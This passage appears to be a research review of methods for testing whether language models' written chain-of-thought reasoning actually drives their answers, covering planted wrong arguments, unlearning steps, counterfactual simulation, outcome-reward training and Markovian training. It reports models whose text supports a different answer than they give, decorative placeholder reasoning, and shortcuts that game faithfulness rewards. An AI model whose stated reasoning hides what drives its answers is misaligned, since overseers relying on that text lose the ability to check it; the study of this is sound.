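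They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on one set of these traces. Its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 41.1% after training on the full traces and 49.8% after training on the edited ones. Training on traces cut by a lightweight program that had learned to predict the cutting point gave 49.3%. Removing the same average length at random gave 29.0%, so the gain didn't come simply from shorter text. A stronger mathematics model improved by only about two points with the edited traces. These results show how useful the text is for training, not whether the model that wrote it was still using it.

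### A planted argument for a wrong answer

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) extend the inserted-mistake test to current reasoning models. They had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They put this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. They ran 12 open models with and without the planted text, and o3 judged which answer each part of the output supported.

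Suppose the planted argument leads to C but the model answers B. In an open correction, the model identifies the faulty step and explains why it is changing course, so a reader can follow the text to the answer. In a silent correction, the model starts arguing for B without explaining the change, or finishes the argument for C and then answers B. The text then supports a different answer from the one the model gives.

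Han and colleagues count a model as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions. First, its ordinary output must be consistent from reasoning to answer, with any change of position explained. Second, its output after the planted argument must meet the same standard. Third, the planted argument must have influenced the model, meaning that its new reasoning or its answer differs from before. They include only problems where the planted argument contradicts what the model would otherwise have concluded.

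| Model | All tasks | Mathematics | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 47.9% | 89.9% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Super | 68.5% | 44.9% | 80.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.2% | 32.6% | 91.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% | 29.5% | 70.6% |
| MiMo-RL-Zero | 58.7% | 33.5% | 77.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.5% | 33.0% | 79.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.5% | 31.3% | 80.5% |
| MiMo-RL | 46.3% | 7.1% | 85.8% |
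| Qwen3-8B | 42.0% | 38.0% | 48.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 24.9% | 59.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 16.1% | 39.6% |
| Magistral-Small | 26.1% | 7.0% | 45.4% |

Across all models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because what followed the planted argument was inconsistent. The gpt-oss models and Magistral often dropped the planted argument at once without identifying the flaw. The Qwen and R1 models more often became inconsistent later, between the reasoning and the final explanation or answer. Scores were lowest in mathematics and code. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair a mistake in such problems before it can finish, which gives it more occasions to do so silently, while a legal question allows several defensible arguments.

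Model size didn't predict the score, and neither did accuracy after adjustment for model and task. Training made more difference. In two model families, supervised fine-tuning on example solutions left the score close to the base model's, but adding reinforcement learning lowered it from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other.

The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. The share of problems included ranged from 54% to 92% depending on the model, so the scores don't all cover the same questions. Qwen3-8B often left its reasoning empty when it reviewed papers, which lowered its overall score. Under the formula for the influence condition, a model also fails if it finds the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, because neither the conclusion of its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Yet its text explains exactly what it did. Lack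 of influence was a secondary cause of failure, so this problem probably affects a minority of cases.

### Unlearning a step

Editing the reasoning text does not change the model's weights. If someone deletes the sentence "eyeglasses bend light", the weights may still encode that fact, and the model may still use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove a step's content from the weights in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*.

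In one unlearning test, researchers have the model write a chain of reasoning, split it into sentences, and fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each sentence. The fine-tuning makes the sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less probable in that context. A KL penalty keeps the copy close to the original model on sentences from four other questions, and the training adjusts only one matrix in each layer, where earlier research had located stored facts. The researchers then ask each copy to answer the question without reasoning. If unlearning any of the sentences changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful.

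The procedure appeared precise. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one science benchmark, it reduced the probability of the target sentence by 43%, while answers to 20 unrelated questions stayed the same 98% of the time. Accuracy on a general exam benchmark went from 63.9% to 63.8%. Across four models and five benchmarks, unlearning changed the answer on between 22% and 86% of questions. In 15 of the 20 comparisons, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into the text did. When the answer changed, the reasoning usually changed too, and a judge model classified the new reasoning as supporting a different answer in 67% to 94% of the cases it examined.

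The altered copy answers without reasoning, so the test can include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. This excludes the problems for which written reasoning is most useful, those the model can't solve without it. The test can show that the knowledge stated in a step also supports the model's direct answer, but not that the model reads the step after writing it.

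Tutek and colleagues also found that answers changed more often when the unlearning was stronger, with a correlation of 0.89, and took this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. But the same pattern would appear if stronger unlearning simply did more damage to the model.

*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by repeating the procedure with two controls. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another question. In the other, it unlearned the target sentence with its words in random order. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the real step changed the answer on 36.3% of questions, compared with 22.1% for the irrelevant sentence and 24.7% for the shuffled one. Unlearning an irrelevant sentence therefore produced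 more than half of the apparent faithfulness. In one example, the model changed its answer about eyeglasses after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

Unlearning the irrelevant sentence hardly changed the probability of the real step, so the model hadn't unlearned that step by accident. The scoring rule is probably part of the problem. A chain counts as faithful if unlearning any of its steps changes the answer at any of five stages, so a four-step chain has 20 chances to count. If each had an independent 2% chance of changing the answer by accident, about a third of such chains would count as faithful. The true figure would be lower because successive stages of the same unlearning aren't independent, but the rule would help explain why longer chains scored higher in the control runs too.

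After subtracting the controls, the real step still has an effect of 14.2 points with the irrelevant sentence and 11.6 with the shuffled one. The second subtraction may be too large, because a model can partly recover a sentence's meaning from its shuffled words. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the remaining effect was much smaller. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach an answer, but they didn't test this.

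### Removing shared features

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) intervenes on hidden states, which avoids retraining the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks down a hidden state into a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers treat such features as approximate concepts. The model answers a question directly, then answers it again after reasoning. Wang and colleagues find the features active at the answer position in both runs, subtract them from the hidden state in the direct run, and measure how much the probability of the answer falls.

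Across five models and four benchmarks, removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. The amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the effect. Questions with above-average overlap had an above-average effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result also depended heavily on the layer. In one Llama model, the fall in probability differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a single faithfulness score for that model would depend on which layer was tested.

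Like the unlearning test, this test mainly intervenes on a direct answer. The model can read the question in both runs, so the shared features could come from the question. A large effect shows that the direct and reasoned answers have a common basis, but it doesn't show that information passed through the written text.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

Faithful reasoning should help a reader predict how the model would answer a slightly different question. To test this, an experimenter gives a second model, the simulator, the original question, reasoning and answer, then asks it to predict the first model's answer to a changed version of the question.

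In the earlier example of the Stanford professor's hint for D, the changed question omits the hint. The simulator will predict D again if the model justified D by the chemistry alone, but will expect a different answer if the model wrote that it followed the professor.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this test into a training method:

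1. They create pairs of questions, either by adding a hint or by having a model write a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least".
2. The model answers both questions, with reasoning.
3. A simulator reads the reasoning for one question and predicts the answer to the other. If the prediction is correct, they label the reasoning faithful.
4. When the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it, for example to state that the hint influenced the answer. It has up to ten attempts to write a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
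5. Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the failed reasoning less probable. The whole process then repeats for up to six rounds.

The model also has to avoid claiming an influence that wasn't there, so Hase and Potts score the simulator on how well it identifies both influenced and uninfluenced answers. Training raised this score for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four benchmarks. On one of them, the simulator identified 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model reasons that it was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no.

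Training didn't make the model ignore hints, and it wasn't meant to. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points. Rewriting was about five times faster than reinforcement learning with the same reward, and it worked better on kinds of hint the model hadn't seen in training.

The method did much less for ordinary changes to the question, raising the simulator's accuracy by about two points. To see where the gain came from, Hase and Potts compared this simulator with one that saw the answer but not the reasoning. On two of the four benchmarks, both simulators improved, so the model's answers had become more predictable without the reasoning becoming more informative. The method also helped less with hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The score rose from 53% to 57% for these, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. Training on hints also did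 not carry over to ordinary changes, which suggests that the model learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than to describe its reasoning in general.

A model's written reasoning can earn a good simulation score even if the model doesn't use it, and the same is true of sufficiency. An accurate account that the model never uses would be enough for someone monitoring the model for hidden influences, but not for a system that has to get its answer from the text.

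### When the answer stays the same

If an experimenter changes a number in the reasoning and the model still gives its original answer, the reasoning may have been post-hoc, or the model may have recomputed the original number from the question. A low probability of necessity has the same two possible explanations. Hiding the question would rule out the second. A third possibility is that the original number also appears elsewhere in the chain, where the model can still read it.

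*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step "decorative" if small random changes to its numbers hardly affect the answer, and "true-thinking" if they do. The test also changes numbers in the surrounding text, which should help when a step's content appears twice. The model must then answer immediately, so it can't write out a correction. It could still correct the number internally, which would make the step look decorative even though the model normally relies on it.

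Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found evidence of this kind of internal correction. They had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers in a fixed format: 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. In 256 such chains, they changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next number changed to match. On average, it did 39.3% of the time. Even at the last step, where the model only has to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and gave the original sum otherwise. The usual interpretation would be that the model doesn't rely on much of its written reasoning.

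Kang and colleagues also let the model continue writing after the change. In a sample of 60 continuations, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of cases, carried it through to a wrong sum in 3.3%, invented an extra step to get back to the right sum in 10%, and gave the right sum with no proper explanation in 13.3%. They point out that an open correction, though it looks like real reasoning, might also occur because the model already had the right sum.

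Kang and colleagues then examined one of the addition steps more closely by altering the hidden state at a single layer instead of the text. Changes in the middle layers usually carried through to the next number, but after changes in earlier or later layers the model mostly kept to the original. They think the model's early layers check the text for errors, and the model then shifts attention away from a number that looks wrong.

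To test this explanation, they altered the text again but fixed the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier position:

| Attention pattern | Next number follows the altered text |
|---|---|
| Model free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from other runs with an altered number | 14.7% |
| Copied from runs with no alteration | 73.3% |

So when the model has to read the chain as it normally would, it usually relies on the number it finds there. The low figure in the first row largely reflects the model's reaction to the tampering. The model seems mostly to ignore the step in one version of the experiment and mostly to use it in another. These results come from one simple task, which the model may be able to do without writing anything, and the effect was weaker for most of the other steps. They are still a good reason not to treat an unchanged answer as proof that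 the reasoning was post-hoc.

### When the answer changes

A changed answer is easier to interpret, but it can also mislead. Half a chain of reasoning or a row of dots is unlike most training text, and the model may do worse because the input is unfamiliar. Lanham and colleagues suspected this when long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two benchmarks. Changing the weights raises a similar problem, since unlearning an irrelevant sentence as a control often changed the answer.

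It helps to check whether the new answer follows from the edit. If changing 511 to 611 makes the next sum exactly 100 higher, the model almost certainly used the altered number. If the answer changes in some other way, the edit may only have disrupted the model. Lanham and colleagues counted any change of answer, whereas Kang and colleagues counted only changes that matched the edit. Mitsuhashi and colleagues showed that an equally large but irrelevant edit is a useful comparison.

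Interventions inside the network have a similar problem. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing an internal representation activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Copying attention from other problems also creates an unnatural condition, so their figure of 73.3% could be too high for the same reason.

### Testing the tests

It is hard to tell which of these tests work, because nobody can look up the true reasons for a model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, get around this by creating models whose reasons they already know. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful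 for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A working test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which a test that scored at random would do half the time.

They compared seven measures in this way on fact-checking, analogies, counting and questions that require several facts. The measures included truncation, inserted mistakes, paraphrase, filler and a form of simulation. All seven often failed to beat the random baseline. Measures that recorded how much the answer's probability changed did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed.

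This is a serious result for the tests on text, but it has limits. A yes-or-no measure often gives both explanations the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure, so some of the measure's disadvantage comes from the formula. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, by stating the false fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves instead of using the models' own. The results therefore show how well the measures detect a mismatch between a short supplied explanation and a fact in the prompt, but they may not carry over to pages of reasoning that a model wrote to solve a problem it couldn't solve otherwise.

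## What rewarding only correct answers does to the reasoning

With an outcome-only reward, a model can earn full marks by working through a problem in writing, or by solving it internally and writing something irrelevant. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined which of these happens. They trained small models on 40 puzzle tasks and scored the reasoning before and after training. (They are not the group that pruned chains using probabilities of sufficiency and necessity.)

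### Causal Importance of Reasoning

One of their scores, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), uses truncation to measure how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut a chain of T tokens after each token k, make the model answer at once, and record p_k, the probability of the answer that the model gave after the full chain. Then

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), with k running from 1 to T

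JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. It is the average of the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. In bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the model's final answer and anything else.

Suppose a chain has four tokens. One model works out its answer as it writes, while another has settled on the answer before it starts:

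| Tokens kept | Works it out: p_k | JS | Already settled: p_k | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **Mean (CIR)** | | **0.25** | | **0.0004** |

For the top row, the midpoint of 0.25 and 0.95 is 0.60. The divergence is the entropy at the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two distributions, or 0.97 − ½(0.81 + 0.29) = 0.42 bits.

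CIR depends on both how much the answer's probability changes and how late it changes. A model that solves a problem in the first tenth of its chain and then checks its work for the rest will have a low CIR, even though it used that first tenth to reach its answer. A value near zero is easier to interpret because it means the answer was settled almost from the first word.

### Sufficiency of Reasoning

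The other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether a reader needs the question:

1. Delete the model's answer from the reasoning wherever it appears word for word.
2. Ask a verifier model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the remaining text and give the answer, once with the question and once without it.
3. Score the chain 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Despite its name, SR is closest to what Jia and colleagues call completeness, because it tests whether the question adds anything once the reasoning is known. Deleting the answer from the reasoning stops a chain that only states the answer, such as "The answer is 42", from scoring well.

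Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive because a capable verifier can fill in missing steps. As written, the formula would also give the maximum score to a chain so vague that the verifier outputs "no answer found" both times. But vague chains scored near zero, so the verifier presumably tended to produce an answer when it was given the question.

SR can also be too strict. On a question about family relationships, one trained model wrote only that Lucas is the father of James and answered "father". That is enough for such an easy question, but deleting "father" leaves the verifier with no reasoning to follow.

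### Results on 40 tasks

The tasks come from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 puzzle generators with automatic scoring. They include geometry, equations, word sorting, matrix rotation and 4×4 sudokus. Yu and colleagues chose tasks on which a 3-billion-parameter model had some success but room to improve. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, all of which could follow instructions but had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning. For each task, they trained with GRPO on 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

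The main results are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the score fell | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Rank correlation between starting and final score | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Rank correlation between change in score and gain in accuracy | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. CIR and SR both rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Each score fell on fewer than half of all tasks, so the training didn't generally make reasoning worse, but it didn't reliably improve it either.

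The low-scoring chains often restate the task. On the sudokus, the trained model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers by making each row, column and square contain every digit once and then gave its answer. On futoshiki, another number-placement puzzle, it wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the correct numbers.

The other models followed a similar pattern, with some differences by size. The smallest Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model still had a CIR near zero on some tasks, but its SR generally improved. On futoshiki, the Llama model ended training with the chain "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

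Results were better on harder mathematics. On the most difficult level of a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so the 50-point threshold is only approximate.

Even there, a more explicit chain could be wrong. One problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model's chain instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. A reader can follow this chain to the answer, and the outcome reward reinforces it because the answer is correct.

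### The same training without reasoning

Yu and colleagues suspected that the models could learn many of these tasks without writing anything useful. To test this, they repeated the training, changing only the prompt so that the models answered immediately.

On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. So leaving out the written reasoning didn't reduce average accuracy on the tasks where it had looked useless. This comparison is good evidence that the low scores weren't just a product of how the tests work, because it doesn't involve cutting text or using a verifier.

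### Other measurements of reinforcement learning

Studies that measure faithfulness in other ways disagree about the effect of this training. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares finished models from several companies and reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning was the best predictor of faithfulness, although the Grok and Gemini models were exceptions. These models also differ in many other ways. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids this problem by following one model family, Olmo 3, through successive stages of training. Its score measures how much a model's explanations help predict the model's behaviour. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the score peaked at 34.3% after the last stage of reinforcement learning.

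By contrast, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that the faithfulness of models that handle both images and text often declined during reinforcement learning. In *FaithRL* (2026), ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully change the share of steps that agreed with a reference solution.

These results don't directly contradict each other, because reasoning can predict a model's behaviour or match a reference solution even if the model doesn't use it. CIR is a more direct test of whether the model uses its reasoning than the other measures, but Yu and colleagues applied it only to small models that had not had this kind of training before.

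### Remedy: a few worked examples first

Reinforcement learning can only reward chains that the model already writes, so it can't reinforce a usable method if none of those chains contains one. The correlation between starting and final scores suggests this explanation, so Yu and colleagues tried giving the model better chains to start from.

They took eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write step-by-step solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The approximate scores at the end were:

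| Worked examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of examples. The model could therefore do much better on these tasks by writing out its reasoning, but the outcome reward alone had produced a weaker method that needed no useful text.

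### Remedy: rewarding the reasoning too

The other remedy needs no worked examples. Yu and colleagues add one of the scores to the reward for each attempt:

reward = outcome reward + α × SR, or reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

To save computation, they estimate CIR from ten cuts per chain instead of a cut after every token. Weights of 1 worked best. Rewarding either score generally raised both. Accuracy rose more slowly at first than with the outcome reward alone, but ended about the same. The added rewards did not reliably help on tasks the model could hardly solve at the start.

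A model could increase SR just by copying the question into its reasoning. A stricter version of SR therefore removes any restatement of the question before the verifier reads the reasoning. The gains persisted under this version.

The chains contained more intermediate steps, but the steps weren't always sound, and neither the CIR reward nor the SR reward requires them to be correct. In one task, the model had to work out how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model trained with the CIR reward listed dozens of three-digit numbers with no apparent source and then answered 557. A model trained with the SR reward calculated that both possible patterns needed 10 swaps and then answered −1.

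Such rewards can also fail. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports that models given credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning was consistent with it learned shortcuts that satisfied the reward, instead of learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid. A reward for individual steps worked better in *FaithRL*, raising the share of faithful steps from 51.4% to 82.5%.

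### When the task forces a model to use its reasoning

On some tasks, a model can't be accurate without using what it has written, whatever the reward. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove a theorem about such tasks. (This is a different team from the one that edited traces of correct solutions.)

The theorem relies on the fact that a network's depth limits how many successive steps one forward pass can perform. A longer input adds parallel operations but no successive steps.

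He and colleagues treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. They call a circuit shallow if, as the input grows, its depth stays constant and its size grows at most polynomially. Its gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. Complexity theorists call this class TC⁰, and earlier work proved that a forward pass belongs to it under standard assumptions about numerical precision.

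The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that a shallow circuit of a given depth and size can achieve on it. He et al. call a task serial if its ceiling stays at least a fixed margin below 100% once inputs are long enough, and maximally serial if the ceiling is practically no better than guessing.

The theorem concerns what happens when an experimenter replaces the chain with text that ignores its content, such as dots, random tokens or a copy of the question. The argument has five steps:

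1. The model reads the question and writes its chain over many forward passes.
2. The experimenter discards the chain and puts the replacement in its place.
3. The model answers from the question and the replacement. Neither depends on the discarded chain, so the passes that produced it have no effect on the answer.
4. Only two operations still matter, producing the replacement and running the final pass. Both are shallow, and two shallow circuits in a row still make a shallow circuit.
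5. The accuracy therefore can't exceed the task's ceiling.

In symbols:

accuracy after replacement ≤ ceiling

accuracy lost ≥ original accuracy − ceiling

The argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so the limit applies to a transformer trained with any reward. But it assumes that the model answers in a fixed number of tokens, so a model that can write a new chain after the replacement may recover. The theorem also doesn't cover replacing the chain with a summary of it, because a summary depends on the chain's content.

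### A task with a known ceiling

To get a number from the theorem, He and colleagues need a task whose ceiling is known. Suppose there are five cups in a row and someone rearranges them n times, each time in one of the 60 ways that amount to an even number of swaps. The model has to name the final arrangement. This is the word problem of the group A₅. Writing down the arrangement after every move solves it, and guessing succeeds one time in 60, or 1.67%.

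The claim that shallow circuits can't beat guessing assumes that they can't solve every problem in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely believe this, but it was unproved when He and colleagues wrote in September 2026. They assume a slightly stronger form, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large input length. The ceiling of 1/60 for this task depends on the assumption, but the theorem itself doesn't.

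A proof by contradiction connects the two. Suppose a shallow circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random sequences of moves. Take any sequence g₁, …, gₙ, choose random moves h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new sequence is completely random, but the inner h's cancel in the product, so the original answer is easy to recover from the new one. Running the circuit on many sequences randomized this way, and comparing the pattern of its answers with its known pattern of errors, would then give the right answer for every original sequence. A shallow circuit could do all of this, which contradicts the assumption that no shallow circuit can solve every sequence.

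Small changes to the task can change the ceiling:

| Task | Guessing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging cups, even moves only (A₅) | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| Rearranging cups, all 120 moves (S₅) | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| Adding numbers modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 |

With all 120 moves, a shallow circuit can count the odd ones to tell whether the final arrangement is odd or even, which rules out half the possible answers. For addition modulo 60, counting gives the whole answer.

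### The accuracy that remains

He and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers to write the arrangement after each even move. These models answered perfectly on sequences of up to 128 moves. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, accuracy was between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the predicted 1.67%.

They also trained models with an outcome-only reward, using GRPO and two other methods on sequences of 32 moves. These models reached 70.9% to 80.4% accuracy with the chain and 1.4% to 1.9% without it. The models had already trained on worked chains for 3,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that an outcome reward would have led them to discover the method. Models trained on only the correct answers, with no chain, did no better than guessing.

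The limit applies to long inputs, and deeper models can handle longer ones. Models trained on the correct arrangement at every position could follow about 8 moves without a chain if they had two layers, about 30 with four layers and about 110 with eight. A large language model has many more layers, so it may solve a short problem of this kind in a single pass even though the general task is serial.

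### Tasks that a model can solve in one pass

If the ceiling is 100%, the theorem allows a model to keep all its accuracy after losing its chain, but doesn't guarantee this. He and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using problems described in words. They compared even permutations with addition modulo 60, and expected that erasing the chain would reduce accuracy little on addition. But with four moves, erasing it cut the largest model's accuracy from 62% to 1% on permutations and from 60% to 1% on addition. The model apparently worked through both tasks step by step instead of using the shortcut available for addition.

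Erasing the chain also lowered accuracy more on longer problems. When the largest model had to count marked items in a text, erasing the chain lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97% on the shortest texts and from 97% to 17% on the longest ones tested.

The ceiling for ordinary mathematics problems is unknown. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the scores of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The same 32-billion-parameter model lost 82 points on problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. Models trained with GRPO lost similar amounts on MATH-500 whether they were rewarded for correct answers or at random. Their reliance on the chain therefore didn't come from the correctness reward and had probably developed earlier.

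These findings are consistent with those of Yu and colleagues, whose puzzles were often small enough for a model to learn to answer directly, without using its written reasoning. An outcome reward doesn't favour either route when both are equally accurate, and what the model writes at the start of training seems to have a large effect on which one it learns. On a serial task with long inputs, only attempts that use the chain can exceed the accuracy ceiling for direct answers, so a model that scores above that ceiling must depend on what it wrote.

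Such dependence doesn't make the chain readable, since the theorem would hold equally for a model that wrote each arrangement in a private code.

It is also harder to draw conclusions from cutting a chain than from erasing it. He et al. built two models that write identical chains and always answer correctly. When they shuffled the chain's tokens, one model still answered perfectly and the other did no better than guessing, even though the answer could still be read from the shuffled text. CIR is measured by truncating the chain, so a high CIR can likewise reflect how a model handles damaged text rather than a need for the reasoning. A model trained with a CIR reward might partly learn to answer badly when its chain is cut short.

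When a task's ceiling is unknown, a practical test is to train a second model to answer directly. If it matches the accuracy of the model that reasons, the written reasoning isn't needed for that accuracy. If it does worse, there may still be a direct route that training didn't find. For example, on one of the word problems with a ceiling of 100%, small models without a chain of thought reached only 25% because they learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed the rest.

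## Training a model to answer without seeing the question

Yu and colleagues added a score to the reward to train a model to use its reasoning, but the model could still read the question when it answered. Markovian training removes the question before the model answers. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and Viteri and colleagues published the current version at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

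A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its present state. In a Markovian language model, the state is a text of limited length. An update function, u, takes the latest input and the old state and produces a new state. A policy, π, predicts what comes next from the state alone. For a single question, the new state is the reasoning, the prediction is the answer, and the same network serves as both u and π. The chunked method in VentureBeat's *New Markovian thinking technique unlocks a path to million token AI* has a similar name, but it keeps the original question in the model's context.

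### The informativeness reward

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning, up to a fixed number of tokens.
2. The program starts a new context that contains the reasoning but not the question.
3. The network processes this context and assigns a probability to the correct answer.
4. The program compares that probability with the one that a frozen copy of the starting model, π′, assigns after reading its own reasoning, R′.

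The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

r = ln π(A | R) − ln π′(A | R′)

If the correct answer has a probability of 60% given the trained model's reasoning and 15% given the frozen model's, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. This reward gives partial credit to reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely, whereas an outcome-only reward treats all wrong answers alike.

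The new context never contained the question, so the network recomputes the hidden states of the reasoning from its words alone. Jia and colleagues' attention masks stop the answer tokens from attending directly to the question but keep the reasoning's original hidden states, which were computed with the question in context.

This design makes the reasoning complete in the sense defined earlier, because the model's answer can depend on the question only through the reasoning. I(Q;A|R) is therefore zero for the answers the model gives. The reward then encourages sufficiency. The model can increase its reward by writing more informative reasoning or by getting better at extracting the answer from that reasoning.

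### The update

As in GRPO, the model writes several chains for the same question, and the program standardizes their rewards within the group. Suppose it writes four, and the frozen model gives the correct answer a probability of 5%:

| Chain | Probability of the correct answer | Reward | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.89 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −0.98 |
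| 4 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −0.98 |

The frozen model writes only one chain per group, so its log-probability shifts all four rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels this shift. If the frozen model's baseline were 1% instead of 5%, every reward would be higher but the scores in the last column would be the same. The baseline therefore helps measure progress but doesn't affect the update.

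In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the model. Here the network being trained also computes the reward, so changing its weights changes the reward for a given chain. The chain rule gives two terms:

∇E[r] = E[ r × ∇ln u(R | Q) + ∇ln π(A | R) ]

The first term makes high-scoring chains more probable. The second makes the correct answer more probable given a chain the model has already written, much as supervised training on correct answers would. Viteri and colleagues weight the two terms equally. The group's average has to count as a constant in the second term. Otherwise the term would vanish, because standardized scores always add up to zero.

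They also subtract a KL penalty, weighted at 0.1, that keeps the written reasoning close to what the starting model would write for the same question. The penalty does not apply to the answering step.

### Results against a model that sees the question

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way, except that it could still read the question when it answered. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The last column is for question-blind training without the second gradient term.

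| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible (twin) | Question hidden, no reward gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 46.6% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 40.7% |
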